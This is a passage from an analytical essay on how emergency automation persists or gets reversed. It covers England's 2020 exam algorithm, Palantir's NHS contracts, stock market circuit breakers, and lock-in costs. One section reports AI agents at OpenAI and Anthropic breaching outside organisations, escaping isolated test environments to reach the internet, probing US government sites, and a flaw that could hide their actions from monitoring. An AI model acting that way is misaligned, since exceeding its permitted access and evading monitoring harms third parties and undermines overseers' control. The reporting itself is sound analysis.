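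A brilliant pupil could therefore miss a top grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done poorly. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and slightly larger classes got a mixture of the two methods. This helped private schools, which teach more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at further education and sixth-form colleges.

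Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades, or about 280,000, mostly by one grade, and had raised about 2 percent. Pupils protested outside the education department. Scotland had already dropped a similar scheme on 11 August, a week after publishing its results. English ministers first offered to let pupils use their mock exam results instead. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock results but withdrew them within hours. On 17 August the government let every pupil have the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

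The teachers' grades were not clearly more accurate than the model's. The share of A and A* grades in England rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to 38 percent, and some popular university courses had to ask students to wait a year. The model wasn't very accurate either. When Ofqual tested it on the 2019 exams, it gave roughly 60 percent of pupils the right A-level grade, even though the test used their actual rank order. The public evidently found it easier to accept teachers' generous mistakes than the formula's harsh ones.

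The reversal also lasted. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms, and teachers set the grades. The second emergency led to less automation than the first, as the restraint view predicts.

### The health data platform

In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) began to bring figures on beds, ventilators, test results and staff sickness into one data store. This would normally have taken years, according to NHS England's *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store*. Palantir's Foundry software combined the data and displayed them to officials. In a government blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), officials promised to use the data only for Covid-19 and to close the store once the outbreak was contained. The contractors would then destroy the data or return them to the NHS.

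Palantir's contracts grew as follows:

| Contract | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contract | March to June 2020 | £1 |
| Extension | Four months from June 2020 | £1 million |
| Two-year contract | 12 December 2020 to 11 December 2022 | £23.5 million |
| Extension | 12 December 2022 to 11 June 2023 | £11.5 million |
| Transition contract | 12 June 2023 to 11 June 2024 | £24.9 million |
| Federated Data Platform, first term | 22 November 2023 to 15 February 2027 | £182.2 million |

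The first two sums come from Digital Health's *NHSX chief met Palantir to discuss data deals months before Covid-19* (2021), and the rest come from the government's contracts register, including Contracts Finder (2020) for the two-year deal and Contracts Finder (2023) for the last. The five contracts before the Federated Data Platform totalled about £61 million.

The government bought the two-year deal with Palantir through a framework that did not require it to publish a tender. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and openDemocracy, went to court over it. According to a law firm involved in the case, cited in Digital Health's *Palantir's contract 'won't be extended without public consultation'* (2021), the government agreed in March 2021 not to extend the contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public.

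Digital Health's *Palantir gets £11.5m six-month NHS contract extension* (2023) reports that, by January 2023, NHS England was justifying keeping Palantir on the grounds that changing contractor would cause "significant inconvenience" and duplicate costs. The 2023 transition contract was meant to help the NHS leave Palantir, and NHS England's *Palantir Foundry Transition & Exit Contract* (2023) describes a safe exit from the incumbent supplier to a new one. It also describes the platform's products as serving both Covid-19 and elective recovery, the effort to shorten waiting lists for planned treatment.

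The new supplier was a group led by Palantir. Its contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years, as NHS England announced in *New NHS software to improve care for millions of patients* (2023). Palantir had an advantage over every rival because it had spent more than three years learning what the NHS wanted, at the NHS's expense. But the tender was open and several assessors judged the bids, so the award does not prove that the NHS could not have chosen another supplier.

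The UK government could have ended Palantir's NHS contract in March 2027. Ministers concluded that removing the company would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told Parliament that the contract would run until 2029 and that a new tender would start in the second half of 2027. He called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination", and said that the NHS must avoid over-dependence, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

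The NHS platform mostly supports decisions rather than making them, so the lasting result was a supplier and its software. Such software can still affect what officials decide. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how China's Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders after the An Lushan rebellion because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems seemed urgent. There is no evidence that the NHS platform has had this effect, but the history shows how an emergency channel for information can become a permanent source of power.

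### What differed between the two cases

It was easy to see whom the exam algorithm had harmed. Each disappointed pupil had the wrong grade in writing, and a teacher who could confirm that it was lower than expected. A hospital that schedules operations badly also harms patients, but they cannot easily tell whether the software, a staff shortage or bad luck caused the harm.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their use of AI. He argues that such governments handle mistakes internally before the public notices them, but his data would look the same if they made fewer mistakes. If he is right, a competent health service would face less pressure than a less competent one to withdraw a faulty system.

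The exam algorithm also had a ready alternative, because teachers' grades for every pupil were already on file. Ministers could replace the model without training anyone or buying anything. People disagreed about how ready an alternative was for the NHS. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) pointed out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Hegarty was writing for Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS. If ministers had ended the contract in March 2027, that support could have lasted until March 2029, which is when the extension they chose ends. Much would depend on what the support covered and cost, but if the clause works as described, the NHS could have left without having a replacement ready by March 2027.

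Hospital trusts also depend on the platform less than the contract's size suggests. NHS England counted 139 trusts as live on it in June 2026. The Week repeats an official's claim, quoted in the London Review of Books, that 52 of them used none of the platform's applications. Those trusts would lose little if it disappeared. The government has also acknowledged that some trusts have better tools of their own, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*.

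Another difference is that the exam model failed clearly and all at once, while nobody has established whether the platform works. NHS England claimed that the platform had shortened delays in discharging patients and increased the number of operations, then conceded that it could not say whether the platform had caused these changes. In July the statistics regulator criticised NHS England's evidence. An evaluation by Imperial College London is due in 2029, the year the contract ends. Without a clear failure, critics have had to argue about value, trust and sovereignty, and such arguments rarely force a minister to act within four days.

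### Market circuit breakers

Automated systems sometimes cause the emergency. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors used programs that sold automatically as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and triggered more selling. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this selling explains.

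In 1988 American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far. At first, a 250-point drop in the Dow stopped trading for one hour, and a 400-point drop stopped it for two hours. Programs could resume trading when the halt ended.

The market-wide trading halts did not help in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because the market never fell far enough to trigger one. A smaller safeguard helped when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in a heavily traded futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price then stopped falling and began to recover, though many individual shares continued to trade at absurd prices for several more minutes. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares, and later price limits. They also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts, so that a 7 percent fall now stops trading for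 15 minutes.

The new thresholds halted American trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Trading resumed smoothly each time, but central banks were also intervening heavily, so the halts alone do not explain the market's eventual recovery. China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, because investors triggered halts by rushing to sell before trading stopped.

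A stock market circuit breaker stops automated trading for a few minutes and then lets it resume. This works partly because waiting 15 minutes to sell a share is less dangerous than waiting for a ventilator. The halt also applies to every trader at once, so nobody loses business to a rival by stopping. And exchanges set the conditions for restarting in advance, so officials don't have to negotiate them during a panic. A health ministry that paused its software would have only the last of these advantages, and only if it had also set those conditions beforehand.

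### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. According to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

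OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again in future.

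The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Since it ended on 1 October, the incident would date to about 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. To test its defences, OpenAI had other AI agents try to escape from their isolated environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the internet. After fixing the flaws the agents had found, the company resumed reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, and let its staff use its most advanced models again. It now bars internet access while training those models.

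On 23 October, OpenAI announced the resumption of frontier AI training. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

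If the competition view is right, pauses should be short because rivals gain from them, and these lasted from 11 days to several weeks. But we would also expect short pauses if the engineers repaired the fault quickly. The ban on internet access is some evidence for the restraint view because it outlasted the pause, but it is a company policy that OpenAI can drop as easily as it adopted it.

OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to restart. It therefore failed Rossiter's condition that those who hold an emergency power should not decide when the emergency is over. OpenAI would also have lost money by waiting longer, so its confidence in its safeguards is weak evidence that they were adequate, and verified fixes would have been better evidence.

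### Lock-in and the cost of switching back

Lock-in occurs when a system has become so hard to withdraw that it stays even if people would no longer choose it. Wuttke and colleagues describe how this can result from "failure by success", in which a government uses AI more widely because of early efficiency gains and doesn't see its loss of control until later. They also note that outside suppliers often set the terms of the delegation, which leaves the government in a poor position to renegotiate.

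The earlier example with invented numbers shows how lock-in works. Once the emergency is over and a minute of delay costs 1 again, a decision costs 50 with the machine and 30 with people, who are wrong 2 percent of the time and take 10 minutes longer. Using people therefore saves 20 per decision. If switching back to them costs 5,000, the savings cover that after 5,000 / 20 = 250 decisions, or about six weeks for an authority that allocates ventilators six times a day.

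Lost skills, trapped data, contracts and rivals each change a different part of the sum:

| What has changed | Cost per decision, people | Gain from switching back | Decisions needed to repay the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 250 |
| Disuse raises human error to 3% | 40 | 10 | 500 |
| Disuse raises human error to 4% | 50 | 0 | Never repaid |
| Data are hard to get at, so people take 25 minutes longer | 45 | 5 | 1,000 |
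| A contract penalty doubles the switching cost | 30 | 20 | 500 |
| A faster rival raises the cost of a minute to 2.5 | 45 | 5 | 1,000 |

Losing skills is the most dangerous of these. A contract penalty delays the point at which switching back to people pays off, but it doesn't reduce the gain from each decision, and the contract eventually ends. Once lost skills raise human error to 4 percent, that gain is gone, even though people were once cheaper and the machine has not improved. A sensible official would then keep the machine even if the supplier offered to remove it for free.

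The authority can solve this by retraining people first. Suppose that costs another 10,000 and brings human error back down to 2 percent. The authority would then recover the full 15,000 after 750 decisions, or about four months at six a day. Retraining is therefore worthwhile when judged over several years, though mistakes made during it would add to the cost.

Rivals cause a form of lock-in that no single organisation can remove. If the harm from a minute's delay rises to 3 because an enemy or competitor has automated, the gain is again zero, even with fully skilled staff. An army could then return to human decisions only if the other side did too, or if it found a way to make delay matter less, such as hardening a base to survive a first strike.

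The exam algorithm had almost no switching cost, because the teachers' grades already existed and teachers had not stopped assessing pupils. The NHS faced the costs of a contract and of moving data and software. How hard it would be to leave also depends heavily on how far its staff's skills have declined. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that NHS staff build and maintain many of the national products, that patient records stay in separate systems, and that users can export data at any time. If so, leaving should be expensive but possible. These are the buyer's claims, though, and the government's decision to take two more years suggests that moving is harder in practice.

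### Safeguards for reversal

With a sunset clause, somebody must argue for keeping the system, rather than for spending 5,000 to remove it. But the clause does not change the gain from switching back. If nobody can do the work by hand when the expiry date arrives, renewal is the sensible choice, and officials will renew.

The NHS contracts each had an end date, but each time the NHS signed another contract with the same supplier. In January 2023 the stated reason was that there was no time to run a separate competition for a replacement. An end date therefore needs to be paired with an earlier date by which the authority must start preparing the alternative.

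The plan for 2029 leaves little room for delay. Frith expects the tender to take 18 months, so it must begin by the end of September 2027 to finish by the time the contract expires at the end of March 2029. Even that would leave no time to move hospitals to a new system. Frith promised only that the tender would begin in the second half of 2027. The original terms allowed two further one-year extensions, to March 2031, and a delayed tender would create pressure to use them or to pay for Palantir's exit support.

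Manual fallback drills directly address the loss of skills. There is fairly good evidence that practice matters, and it suggests that the content of the drill matters too. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand flying had held up well despite little practice, but they often struggled with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A ventilator authority should therefore have its coordinators practice weighing competing requests, not just finding the paper forms.

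Drills cost the most when skills fade fastest. In the simple crisis described earlier, a minute of delay cost 10, so a decision cost 120 with people and 50 with the machine. If coordinators made ten real decisions a month by hand for a year, the extra cost would be 10 × 12 × 70 = 8,400. If this practice kept their error rate at 2 percent instead of rising to 4, it would save 20 on each later decision and recover its cost after 420 decisions. Practising on invented cases would cost less, but staff would learn under less pressure.

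NHS England tests every year whether its platform can recover from an outage, and the contract lets it take control of the service in an extreme event. These precautions are useful, but they don't show whether hospitals can run without the platform. A better test would be to switch off one application at a few hospitals for a day and count how many operations or discharges went wrong.

Having several suppliers lowers the cost of changing firms, but that benefit alone can be hard to justify paying for. Suppose a second supplier costs 2,000 a year and reduces the cost of switching from 5,000 to 1,000. The authority saves 4,000 if it switches, so it comes out ahead only if the chance of switching in any year is more than one half. A second supplier may still be worthwhile because competition lowers prices and because the second system can take over if the first one fails.

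The suppliers also have to be independent. NHS England encourages other firms to build applications for its platform, but Palantir owns the underlying software, so a hospital could buy applications from ten suppliers and still depend on Palantir. A government can change supplier even for sensitive work. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that France's intelligence agencies replaced Palantir's software with a French company's. In an opinion piece for TechRadar, *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*, a software company's security chief objects that a new supplier would inherit the hospitals' old systems and the connections between them.

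Replacing one automated system with another also leaves the decisions with software. Switching would get the ventilator authority a better price and perhaps a better formula, but if its coordinators had not allocated ventilators by hand for five years, the authority would be no closer to managing without an automated system.
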